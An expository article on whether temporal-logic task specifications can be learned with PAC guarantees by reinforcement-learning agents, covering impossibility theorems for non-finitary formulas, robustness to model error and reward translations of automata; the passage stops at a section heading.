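# Do Formal Task Specifications Survive Approximate Optimization by Learning Agents?

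## Learning agents, temporal-logic tasks and near-optimal policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. Its task is usually defined by a reward, a number it receives after each step and whose total over time it tries to maximize. Over the past decade or so, many researchers have replaced the hand-written reward with a formula of temporal logic. Computer scientists first used this language to state what a program must and must not do while it runs, and it can express tasks such as "always stay safe and eventually reach the goal". The formula is exact, but the learner has only finitely many trials, works with estimates, and ends up with behaviour that is at best close to optimal.

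### The environment and the learner

The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A labelling function L assigns each state the basic facts that hold there, such as "up" or "goal", which are called atomic propositions. The agent starts in s₀ and acts forever, producing an infinite run of states and actions. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history so far and may choose actions at random. A policy that depends only on the current state is called memoryless.

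The learner knows S, A and s₀ but not P, so it has to sample transitions. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) give it a simulator with two functions: reset, which returns the environment to s₀, and step, which takes an action and returns a next state drawn from P. The learner therefore has to reach a state before it can sample what happens there. With a generative model, it can instead choose any state and action and receive a sampled next state. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) treats acting with resets as a special case of this, in which each query must either continue from the last sampled state or go back to s₀. Anything that is impossible with a generative model is therefore also impossible for a learner that can only act and reset.

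### Three control tasks in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes infinite runs. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators:

- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- ψ U φ: φ holds at some step, and ψ holds at every step before it.

Only X and U are basic. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

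Yang and colleagues write three classic control problems as temporal-logic formulas. Cart-pole, in which a cart must balance a pole, is "G up". Mountain car, in which a car must reach the top of a hill, is "F goal". The pendulum problem, in which the agent must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, is "F G up", meaning that from some moment on the pendulum stays up.

The usual rewards for the same problems specify more than the formulas do. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, *Cart Pole* gives +1 per step and ends the episode when the pole tilts beyond 12 degrees, when the cart strays too far from the centre, or after 500 steps. *Mountain Car* gives −1 per step until the car reaches a flag or 200 steps have passed. For the pendulum, the reward is −(θ² + 0.1·θ̇² + 0.001·τ²), where θ is the angle from upright, θ̇ the angular velocity and τ the torque. The weights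 0.1 and 0.001 are design choices that don't follow from the phrase "get it up and keep it up". But the terms they weight penalize fast motion and high torque, which the formula "F G up" does not. A pendulum that settles upright after a million steps of wild thrashing satisfies that formula just as well as one that rises smoothly.

For an LTL formula, the quality of a policy π is its satisfaction probability V(π), the probability that a run under π satisfies the formula. V* is the supremum of V(π) over all policies, and a policy is ε-optimal if V(π) ≥ V* − ε. An ε-optimal policy can still fail often if V* is low. For example, if V* is 0.6, a 0.01-optimal policy may satisfy the formula in only 59% of runs.

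### Why researchers prefer formulas to hand-written rewards

Part of the motive is practical. For eight of the autonomous-driving publications that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined, authors described how they arrived at their reward, and in all eight cases they had tuned it by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Even a finished reward can miss its purpose. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined a benchmark's rewards for walking and crawling in simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. The raters were two of the paper's own authors, but hopping backwards is clearly unnatural. A formula would not automatically have done better, since a robot that hops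 to the finish also satisfies "F finish".

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) shows a deeper difficulty with a small example. An agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state on the way, which is written in LTL as "¬bad U goal". Action a₁ passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. Action a₂ reaches the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it leaves the agent in a bad state forever. Since a₁ never satisfies the formula, a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1.

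A designer could try to produce that choice with a reward of +1 at the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, discounted by a factor of 0.8 per step so that later rewards count for less. Under this reward, a₂ beats a₁ exactly when r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At p = 0.3, the left-hand side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. The reward adds up time spent in bad states, so a modest risk of being stuck outweighs one certain touch, however the designer sets r. The designer would have to know the slip probability p in advance to find out whether a suitable penalty exists, while the temporal-logic formula stays the same for every p. Littman and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a small memory that records whether the agent has already touched a bad state, so that the first touch counts as failure and later ones change nothing.

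Alur and colleagues add two further advantages. Anyone can check a finished policy against the formula, regardless of how the agent learned it. The learner also has the formula from the start, so it can use the formula's structure to break the task into parts, whereas it discovers a reward only by exploring.

People can misread a formula even though it is precise. *STL* (2023) tested whether people could use temporal-logic specifications to judge what a system would do. The results suggest that such specifications are not inherently easy to interpret, and that specialists in formal methods are overconfident about this. A mistaken formula precisely specifies the wrong task, and the learning theory takes the formula as given.

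### Classes of specification

How hard a formula is to learn depends on how much of a run one must see to know whether it satisfies the formula. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli classified LTL formulas in roughly this way in the late 1980s, and five of their classes matter most here. In the table, a "beginning" is any finite initial part of the run.

| Class | When a run satisfies the formula | Example | In words |
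|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | The first H steps settle it, for some fixed H | a ∧ X a | a holds for the first two steps |
| Safety | Every beginning is acceptable | G a | a always holds |
| Guarantee | At least one beginning is good | F a | a holds at some point |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many beginnings are good | G F a | a keeps coming back |
| Persistence | All but finitely many beginnings are good | F G a | a eventually holds for good |

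Reachability, "F goal", is the simplest guarantee formula. (The class name is unrelated to guarantees about learning.) Cart-pole is a safety task and pendulum swing-up a persistence task. Real tasks mix the classes. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe an office robot that must visit two offices again and again (recurrence), keep out of the conference room while it is busy (safety) and visit the break room at least once (guarantee). According to *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023), every LTL formula is equivalent to a combination of recurrence and persistence formulas joined by "and" and "or".

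*On bounded specifications* (2001) uses topology to show that finitary formulas are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee formulas. If the first H steps of every run determine whether it satisfies the formula, then both success and failure show up in a finite beginning, so the formula belongs to both classes. Conversely, if a formula belongs to both classes, every violating run has a beginning after which failure is certain, because it is a safety formula, and every satisfying run has a beginning after which success is certain, because it is a guarantee formula. If no single H worked for all runs, there would be beginnings of every length that left the outcome undecided. Since there are finitely many labels, each beginning can be extended by one step in only finitely many ways, so one could construct an infinite run whose every beginning is undecided. But that run must either satisfy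 or violate the formula, so one of its beginnings must already decide the outcome. This contradiction shows that a single H works for all runs.

It is easy to switch between a non-finitary task and a finitary one without noticing. "G up" is not finitary, because a pole that has stood for a billion steps may still fall. The 500-step version in Gymnasium is finitary, so it is strictly a different task.

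### From a formula to a reachability problem

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms are designed for goals that depend on the current state, but whether an LTL formula is satisfied depends on the whole run. A three-step construction makes it possible to use these algorithms for LTL tasks.

**Formula to automaton.** A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that changes state as it reads the labels of a run. Some of its transitions are marked as accepting, and it accepts the run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. For the two-office patrol, Manganaris and colleagues draw a three-state machine that cycles through its states as the robot visits both offices. The run satisfies the formula if the machine keeps completing this cycle forever. The frequency of accepting transitions does not matter, provided they continue forever. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement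 Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) points out that a policy guaranteed to produce an accepting transition every ten steps is better than one that may produce them at every step but has a 50% chance of never producing any.

Automata of this kind recognise the omega-regular objectives, which include everything LTL can express and more. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot recognise some of these objectives, including "F G up", so Hahn and colleagues use automata that can make one nondeterministic choice and are deterministic afterwards. For "F G up", the automaton waits in one state and at some point jumps to another, which is the right choice only if the pendulum stays up from then on. After the jump, each "up" is accepting and a single failure leads to a dead end. The agent decides when to jump, as if jumping were one more action.

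**Automaton to product MDP.** Each state (s, q) of the product MDP pairs an environment state with an automaton state. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) as before, and the automaton moves to the q′ its rule gives for the current label. The learner can simulate the product without knowing P by running the automaton alongside the environment. The product also supplies the memory the task needs. In a corridor between the two offices, a fixed rule based only on the robot's position would turn it the same way every time, so it would never alternate. In the product, the automaton's state shows which office is due. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that a deterministic memoryless policy on the product is enough to reach the best satisfaction probability,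 and that in the original environment this is a finite-memory policy.

**Product to end components.** An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, that satisfies two conditions: those actions never lead outside the set, and by using them the agent can get from any state in the set to any other. Once inside, the agent can stay for ever and try every state and action in the component infinitely often, with probability 1. Conversely, whatever the policy, the part of the product that a run keeps revisiting is an end component with probability 1. Call an end component accepting if it contains an accepting transition. An agent that enters one can satisfy the formula with certainty from there, and a run that never settles in one does not satisfy it. Hence

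V* = the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching an accepting end component.

For "G up", these components are the regions in which the agent can keep the pole standing indefinitely, so the task reduces to reaching one before the pole falls. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls optimal reachability the core task for all omega-regular specifications.

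When the MDP is known, it is routine to find the good components by graph search and then maximise the probability of reaching them by linear programming or a similar method. The graph search depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are, but a learner does not have this information. A transition that has not occurred in a thousand samples may be impossible or merely rare, and over an infinite run a rare transition can determine whether the task is satisfied. This is why p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability in the environment, appears so often in the theory.

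### What "probably approximately correct" means

Because samples are random, no learner can promise a good policy every time. The standard demand is that it be probably approximately correct, or PAC. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The learner draws N samples and outputs a policy π_N, and it must satisfy

Pr[ V(π_N) ≥ V* − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

In other words, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampling, the policy is within ε of the best possible. In the definition that Yang and colleagues use, N must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states |S| and the number of actions |A|, with constants that may depend on the formula. N cannot depend on P, or therefore on p_min, so the same bound must hold for every environment of a given size, including those whose decisive transitions are extremely rare.

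Alur and colleagues use a variant in which the learner outputs a new policy after every step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of outputs that are not ε-optimal must stay below a bound that depends on |S|, |A|, the size of the formula, 1/ε and 1/δ but, again, not on the transition probabilities. Efficient PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but most LTL formulas are not PAC-learnable.

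Suppose a learner met the standard for "G up", with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, in an environment where perfect balance is possible. With probability at least 95%, it would return a policy that keeps the pole up forever in at least 99% of runs. That would be a strong guarantee about an infinite future to get from finitely many samples, but it is weaker than the formula, which allows no falls. What does a policy within ε of optimal, learned from finite data, still guarantee about the specification?

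## The case that no finite amount of data is enough

For most formulas, no learner can guarantee such a policy. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. Cart-pole's "G up", mountain car's "F goal" and the pendulum's "F G up" are not finitary. For any learning algorithm and any finite number of samples, there is some environment in which the algorithm returns a bad policy with probability close to one half or higher. A faster computer does not help, and neither does a better exploration strategy, since the theorem holds even for a learner with a generative model.

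### Two environments that look the same

The proof begins with three states, g, h and q, and the task "F h". The agent starts in g and has two actions, a₁ and a₂. Either action leaves it in g with probability 1 − p and moves it out with probability p. In the first environment, M₁, an agent that leaves g goes to h if it took a₁ and to q if it took a₂. The second environment, M₂, swaps these destinations. Once the agent is in h or q, it stays there.

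In M₁ the best policy always takes a₁. It reaches h with probability 1 however small p is, because the formula sets no deadline. In M₂ the best policy always takes a₂ and also succeeds with probability 1, so V* = 1 in both environments.

No policy does well in both. Both actions leave g with the same probability p, so the agent leaves sooner or later, and the time at which it leaves has the same distribution in M₁ and M₂. If it happens to be taking a₁ when it leaves, it succeeds in M₁ and fails in M₂, and if it is taking a₂ the results are reversed. For every policy π, therefore,

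V₁(π) + V₂(π) = 1,

where V₁ and V₂ are its satisfaction probabilities in the two environments. If ε is below one half, an ε-optimal policy must have a value above one half, so π can be ε-optimal in at most one of them.

This also holds for policies that depend on the whole history, so letting the agent keep learning after deployment does not help. While the agent is in g, it observes nothing that distinguishes M₁ from M₂, and the first transition from which it could learn the right action also moves it permanently to h or q.

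The learner can tell M₁ from M₂ after sampling a single exit, because the exit shows where one action leads and therefore where the other leads. Until then, its data have the same distribution in both environments. For any rule that turns these data into a policy, the probabilities that the policy is ε-optimal in M₁ and in M₂ add up to at most 1. So in at least one of the environments, a learner that has seen no exit fails to produce an ε-optimal policy at least half the time.

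### How many samples the learner needs

Each sample shows an exit with probability at most p, so N samples show none with probability at least (1 − p)^N. In the less favourable environment, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. The PAC standard allows it to fail with probability at most δ, which gives ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For small p, the right-hand side is close to ln(1/(2δ))/p, so it grows in proportion to 1/p. With δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least 22 samples at p = 0.1, about 2,300 at p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million at p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment.

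The bound does not depend on the tolerance ε, so a user who would accept a policy 0.49 below the optimum needs as many samples as one who wants to be within 0.01. Accepting a higher failure probability δ helps only a little. At δ = 0.4 and p = 0.000001, the bound is still about 223,000 samples. It falls to zero only at δ = 0.5, where a random guess between two options is reliable enough.

The proof rules out every bound that depends only on 1/ε, 1/δ, |S| and |A|, including the polynomial bounds in the PAC definition. The example always has three states and two actions, so any such bound is a fixed number once the user has chosen ε and δ. A small enough p raises the amount of data required above that number.

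### From one formula to every non-finitary formula

The argument for "F h" also applies to "G ¬q" ("never enter q") in the same two environments, because every run ends up in either h or q with probability 1, so avoiding q amounts to reaching h. To extend the result to all non-finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues use what they call uncommittable words. A word here is an infinite sequence of labels, such as "up, up, up, …".

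Take the formula "G up" and a run in which the pole stays up forever. The run satisfies the formula, but no finite part of it secures that outcome, because after any number of steps the pole could still fall. In general, a satisfying word is uncommittable if it consists of a beginning u followed by a pattern v repeated forever, and there is some other continuation that would spoil it after any number of repetitions. Formally, there are finite sequences x and y such that the formula rejects

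u, then v repeated i times, then x, then y repeated forever

for every i. For "G up", u is empty, v is one step of "up", and x and y are steps in which the pole is down. The same choice works for "F G up", since a pendulum that has been upright for a long time may still drop and stay down.

A violating word can also be uncommittable if, after any number of repetitions, some continuation would still satisfy the formula. For example, a run that never reaches the goal violates "F goal", but however long the car has failed, it may still reach the goal at the next step.

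An uncommittable word gives the labels for a larger version of M₁ and M₂. A chain of states labeled with u and then v replaces the single state g. At the end of v the agent chooses between a₁ and a₂. It returns to the start of v with probability 1 − p and exits with probability p. After one exit the labels repeat v forever, and after the other they follow x and then repeat y forever. One continuation satisfies the formula and the other violates it. Satisfying the formula is therefore the same as leaving by the right exit, so the lower bound for "F h" applies unchanged. The number of states depends on the formula but not on p.

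Yang and colleagues prove that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word by translating the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts or rejects a run according to which states keep recurring. If no accepting cycle in the automaton had a path to a rejecting one, success would be certain once the run entered an accepting cycle. Some finite beginning of the run would then settle it, and the formula would be a guarantee formula. So the automaton for any formula outside the guarantee class has a reachable accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting cycle. The labels on the way to the accepting cycle give u, the cycle itself gives v, the path out gives x, and the rejecting cycle gives y. The same argument with accepting and rejecting swapped gives a violating uncommittable word for every formula outside the safety class. Since the finitary formulas are exactly those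 in both classes, every non-finitary formula is outside at least one of them and therefore has an uncommittable word.

### Why finitary formulas escape

With a deadline, a finite number of samples is enough in the three-state example. Suppose the agent only has to avoid q for 500 steps, and the user wants ε = 0.01. If p is below 0.00002, the agent leaves g within 500 steps with probability at most 1%, so both actions are good enough and the learner does not need to know which is which. If p is above 0.00002, about 150,000 samples at g include at least one exit with probability at least 95%, and an exit shows the learner which action is which. So about 150,000 samples are enough whatever p is. Without a deadline, no fixed number is enough, because an exit too rare to appear in the samples still happens eventually with probability 1.

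The general proof turns a finitary formula into an ordinary reward problem. The formula becomes a finite automaton that reaches an accepting state exactly when the first H steps satisfy the formula. In the product of this automaton and the environment, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the accepting state and nothing otherwise. Its expected total reward is then the satisfaction probability, and nothing after step H affects it. PAC algorithms for problems with a fixed horizon already exist. The one that Yang and colleagues invoke needs a number of samples of order

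(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ),

leaving out further logarithmic factors, where |S| now counts the states of the product.

The transition probabilities do not appear in this expression, so every finitary formula is PAC-learnable. That does not make every such task easy to learn, and the bound can be very large. For H = 500 and ε = 0.01, the factor H⁴/ε alone is about 6 trillion, and the number of automaton states may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This upper bound has to hold for every environment, and the three-state example needs far fewer samples.

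### Experiments with published algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the learning algorithms that researchers use for LTL tasks depend on p in this way. They combined five published methods of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning rules (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA), which gave 15 algorithms. They tested each algorithm on "F h" in the environment from the proof and on "F goal" in a grid where each move succeeded with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 and some cells trapped the agent permanently.

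For the first task, they used five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they trained the algorithm repeatedly and recorded how often its policy was ε-optimal for ε = 0.1. They stopped when the standard deviation of the estimated frequency was at most 0.01.

For every p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increased, and reaching a given success rate took more samples when p was smaller. The grid and the other algorithms gave similar results. Someone facing a new environment does not know p, so they cannot tell which curve applies or whether they already have enough samples to be past its steep part.

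The paper says the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate "grows exponentially" as p decreases, which is misleading if read as exponential growth in 1/p. The theoretical bound at δ = 0.1 rises from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001, about a hundredfold increase for a hundredfold decrease in p. The five values of p form a geometric sequence, each about 3.2 times smaller than the one before. A requirement proportional to 1/p therefore grows by a factor of about 3.2 at each step, which makes it exponential only in the number of steps.

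The experiments rule out anything much steeper. If the required number of samples doubled every time 1/p rose by 10, it would double 99 times between p = 0.1 and p = 0.001, and no algorithm would have come close to a 90% success rate within 100,000 samples. The difference matters in practice because, with growth proportional to 1/p, a hazard ten times rarer needs ten times as much data. Collecting that much is demanding but often feasible for someone who knows how rare the hazard is.

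The theorem proves that every possible algorithm fails, which no experiment could establish. The experiments show that the dependence on p also appears in algorithms people use, including in a grid that was not built for the proof.

### "Never" and "almost never"

Littman and colleagues illustrated the difficulty in 2017 with a small example. An agent must stay in a good state forever, a requirement written as the safety formula "G g". At each step, action a₁ keeps it there with probability p₁ and action a₂ with probability p₂, and once the agent leaves, it can't return. If one of these probabilities is 1 and the other is below 1, only the action with probability 1 is near-optimal. With p₂ = 0.999999, an agent that always takes a₂ lasts a million steps on average, but over an infinite run it leaves the good state with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is 0.

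No fixed number of trials can distinguish a probability of 1 from every probability below 1. After a million trials without a slip, we can be 95% confident only that the slip probability is below about three in a million. But even a slip probability of two in a trillion gives a satisfaction probability of 0. Littman and colleagues concluded that LTL formulas are "simply too unforgiving to be used with any confidence in a learning setting".

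Four years later, Alur and colleagues used a closely related example to prove that there is no PAC algorithm for the class of safety specifications. Yang and colleagues independently published their own theorem at about the same time. In Alur and colleagues' environment, the agent can wait in a first state or move to a second state and stay there. In version A, the first state is perfectly safe, but in the second the agent can slip with a small probability η at each step. In version B, the slips happen in the first state instead. An ε-optimal policy for version A must stay in the first state forever with probability at least 1 − ε. In version B, the same policy eventually slips with probability at least 1 − ε. So no policy is ε-optimal in both versions when ε is below one half.

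Suppose an algorithm met their version of the PAC standard, so that with probability at least 0.9 at most N of its outputs were not ε-optimal. The proof looks at its first 2N + 1 outputs, a majority of which must then be good, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose η so small that, with probability at least 0.9, the first 2N + 1 samples contain no slip. For N = 1 million, a slip probability of about 5 in 100 million is small enough.
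2. In version A, with probability at least 0.8, the learner sees no slip and most of its outputs are good for A. The corresponding statement holds for version B.
3. Without slips, the learner's observations are the same as in a third environment in which both states are perfectly safe. If it runs there, most of its outputs must be good for A with probability at least 0.8, and most must be good for B with probability at least 0.8.
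4. Both cannot happen in one run, since two majorities of the same outputs always share at least one policy and no policy is good for both versions. The two probabilities can therefore add up to at most 1, but step 3 makes them add up to at least 1.6.

This contradiction shows that the algorithm cannot exist. Alur and colleagues note that a modified proof gives the same result for reachability. They add that the result also holds for rewards averaged over an infinite run, because such rewards can express safety exactly.

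The two theorems are similar, but they differ in what they claim:

| | Yang and colleagues | Alur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No non-finitary formula is PAC-learnable, even on its own | No single PAC algorithm covers the whole class of safety specifications |
| Specifications | All LTL formulas | Tasks in which every state may carry only permitted labels |
| Access to the environment | Generative model | Reset and step |
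| What must have a bound | Samples before the learner outputs its policy | Outputs that are not ε-optimal, over an endless run |

The first row matters most. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm covers the whole class by finding one formula in it that no algorithm can learn. Their theorem alone leaves open whether some other safety formula with an infinite horizon is learnable. Yang and colleagues answer that question by building a counterexample for each non-finitary formula, so they can say exactly where the boundary between learnable and unlearnable formulas lies. The last row matters less, because Yang and colleagues say that their proof can be adapted to the other way of counting.

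### Why a small model error can ruin a policy

Both proofs depend on the fact that a tiny change in the environment can make a good policy worthless. Suppose a learner estimates the transition probabilities and then computes a policy that is exactly optimal for the estimated model. Alur and colleagues call a specification robust if good enough estimates guarantee that this policy is near-optimal in the true environment. More precisely, for every environment and every ε > 0, there is some η > 0 such that any optimal policy for any model with all transition probabilities within η of the true ones is ε-optimal in the true environment.

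Safety specifications are not robust. For example, an agent that has to stay safe forever may be able to either wait or jump. In the true environment, waiting is always safe and jumping always ends in disaster. In the learner's model, the probabilities are off by one in a billion, so waiting leads to disaster with probability 10⁻⁹ at each step, and jumping leads with probability 10⁻⁹ to a place that is safe forever.

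In this model, an agent that waits forever is certain to meet disaster eventually, so waiting has a value of 0. Jumping immediately has a value of 10⁻⁹, and jumping later is slightly worse, so the only optimal policy is to jump immediately. In the true environment, that policy has a value of 0, while waiting has a value of 1. Reducing the model's error to 10⁻¹⁵ does not change the result. Adapting an example from Littman and colleagues, Alur and colleagues prove that a safety specification can fail in this way for every positive model error, however small.

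Under discounted reward, a small model error does not change the agent's choice in the same situation. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a safe state, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the model's error is η, then in the model waiting forever is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.99η) and jumping at once is worth 1 + 99η. At η = 10⁻⁹, these values are almost 100 and about 1. Waiting is better for every η below 1/11, so the learner would have to misjudge the probabilities by about nine percentage points before it chose to jump.

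This is an instance of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved for discounted reward. In Littman and colleagues' informal version, for any environment and any ε, some degree of model accuracy ensures that optimal behaviour in the model is within ε of optimal in reality. This holds because discounting limits how far ahead the agent needs to look. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after the first thousand steps make up at most about 0.004% of the largest possible total. If there are only a few states, an error of one in a billion per transition changes the probability of any outcome within those thousand steps by at most a few in a million. A learner can therefore choose a horizon that covers nearly all of the reward and sample until its model is accurate enough over that horizon.

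"G g" has no such horizon, because a violation at step one billion counts as much as one at step one. Replacing the formula with a discounted reward would keep the simulation lemma, but Alur and colleagues show that a broad class of such translations cannot guarantee that a near-optimal policy for the reward is also near-optimal for the formula. Their definition of robustness is also too weak for a PAC guarantee, because it lets η depend on the environment, which a PAC bound may not do. Later work therefore uses a uniform version of the condition.

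### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

The theorems show that for every number of samples there is an environment in which that number is too small, but not that there is a single environment in which every number is too small. In the three-state example, a learner that keeps sampling g will eventually see an exit, whatever p is, and from then on it knows the optimal policy. The S-shaped curves in the experiments all reach 1. But the learner cannot know in advance how many samples it will need.

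In practice, learning often succeeds long before anyone could prove that it has. Palasamudram and colleagues ran a reachability algorithm ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks. The algorithm works in stages and halves its guess for the minimum transition probability at each one. In the median benchmark, policy quality levelled off at stage 2. On one benchmark, a model of philosophers who compete for forks, the learner was already acting optimally before the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the optimal value began to converge, at around stage 16.

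This is encouraging, but nine benchmarks cannot show how common hard environments are. In at least one of them, a model of a network protocol, the highest possible probability of reaching the target is 0, so every policy is optimal and early success there is uninformative. Alur and colleagues themselves note that existing algorithms for LTL tasks work well in practice, even in environments with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible.

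The objection that the counterexamples are contrived is fairly persuasive for reachability. With p = 0.000001, even the best policy in the three-state example takes a million steps on average to reach h, and few designers would care about a goal that takes so long. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) calls games "pathological" if the only optimal strategies involve waiting for exponentially many steps, and excludes them by assuming a limit on the expected time to the target.

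For safety the reply is much weaker. A brake that fails once in ten million uses is an ordinary engineering problem, and a designer choosing the better of two brakes is in much the same position as the learner in the proof. The artificial part is the demand for perfection over infinite time, which gives a value of 0 both to a brake that fails once in ten million uses and to one that fails every second time. So whether the theorem is a serious warning depends on whether the designer really means "forever". A designer who needs the brake to work for 100,000 uses has a finitary task, for which a learner can have a guarantee.

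Another weakness of the counterexamples is that they assume the learner knows nothing about the environment. The two environments in each pair differ in which transitions are possible. In M₁, for instance, a₁ can never lead to q, whereas in M₂ it can. A learner that knew which transitions were possible could tell M₁ from M₂ without drawing any samples, even if it didn't know the value of p.

Researchers now treat the theorems as settled, given their assumptions. Asadi and colleagues take it as known that no sample bound of any form exists for reachability, even with a single agent, and Palasamudram and colleagues start from the fact that PAC learning is impossible when the transition probabilities are completely unknown. Researchers disagree about which assumption to give up. Yang and colleagues list four options: use a finitary formula, assume something about the transition probabilities,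 give the temporal operators a less demanding meaning, or let the algorithm report whatever ε it achieves. The last option is always available, but the reported ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing because every policy is 1-optimal.

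## Rewards built from a specification, and why near-optimal policies can fail it

Most researchers who train agents on temporal-logic tasks try to keep the formula and change the learning problem. They translate the formula into rewards on the product MDP, so that the agent receives a reward when the automaton makes progress, and then run a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The best defence of this practice is that nearly every such scheme has some version of a theorem showing that the policy with the most reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

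This approach is practical because the learner needs no model of the environment and can use well-tested methods such as Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. But each of these theorems requires a parameter to be close enough to some limit, and how close depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. The theorems also apply only to policies that are exactly optimal for the reward.

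### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, started from a deterministic Rabin automaton. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (G, B) of sets of states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. For each pair, the agent receives a positive reward in G, a penalty in B and zero reward elsewhere. The designer trains one policy per pair, then checks whether any of them satisfies the formula with probability 1.

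Their theorem applies when some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. For at least one pair, maximizing the reward then finds such a policy, provided that the discount factor is at least some threshold γ* below 1 and the penalty is at least as harsh as some threshold w*. The theorem doesn't give the values of γ* or w*, and it doesn't cover tasks that even the best policy sometimes fails.

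It is also false, as Hahn and colleagues showed with two small examples. In one, an agent moves on a two-by-two grid. It starts in one corner, the opposite corner is forbidden, and it may settle for good in either of the other two cells. The action "rest" keeps it where it is. The action "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. An agent that goes once and then rests always succeeds. But each Rabin pair rewards only one of the two good cells, so an agent trained on that pair leaves the other good cell to try again and risks entering the forbidden one. Its success probability is 1/(2 − p) for one pair and 1/(1 + p) for the other, and both equal two thirds at p = ½. A discount factor closer to 1 does not raise these probabilities.

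The other example has a single pair with an empty B, so there are no penalties. One action guarantees success. The other can fail, but when it works it leads to more frequent accepting transitions. If it works more than half the time, the reward-maximizing policy takes it, because the reward depends on how often accepting transitions occur, while the formula requires only that they keep occurring forever.

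### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues removed the incentive to take accepting transitions often. They use a Büchi automaton and add to the product MDP a state that the agent can never leave. Every accepting transition sends the agent to this state with probability 1 − ζ, where the designer chooses ζ below 1. The agent's only aim is to reach this state.

A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the extra state with probability 1, however rarely they occur. A run with only k of them does so with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions that a policy takes before its run settles in a final component. The policy's probability of reaching the extra state is then at least its satisfaction probability and exceeds it by at most (1 − ζ)f.

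Hahn and colleagues conclude that maximizing this probability gives an optimal policy for the formula whenever

(1 − ζ) · f_max < δ,

where f_max is the largest value of f over all deterministic memoryless policies on the product, and δ is the difference in satisfaction probability between the best of these policies and the next best. If f_max is 20 and δ is 0.01, any ζ above 0.9995 is enough. Both numbers depend on the transition probabilities, so a designer who doesn't know those can't tell whether 0.9995 is high enough.

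If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, optimal policies are correct for every ζ between 0 and 1, because only such a policy is certain to reach the extra state. Q-learning can still fail in this case when ζ is low. Hahn and colleagues tested their method on 21 models, 19 of which belong to this case. In one experiment, they used a model with two long chains of states. One action leads through accepting transitions all the way and then fails for good, while the other earns nothing until it reaches a component where it can accept forever. They trained Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at different values of ζ. At low values, it rated the two actions as equally good, and the resulting policy chose between them at random and satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. It settled on the right action only as ζ came close to 1.

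This is consistent with the theorem. The right action is strictly better at every ζ, but the difference can be too small to learn. If the bad chain has 20 accepting transitions and ζ is 0.5, the bad action reaches the extra state with probability 1 − 0.5²⁰, which is about one millionth less than 1.

### Discounting instead of ending the run

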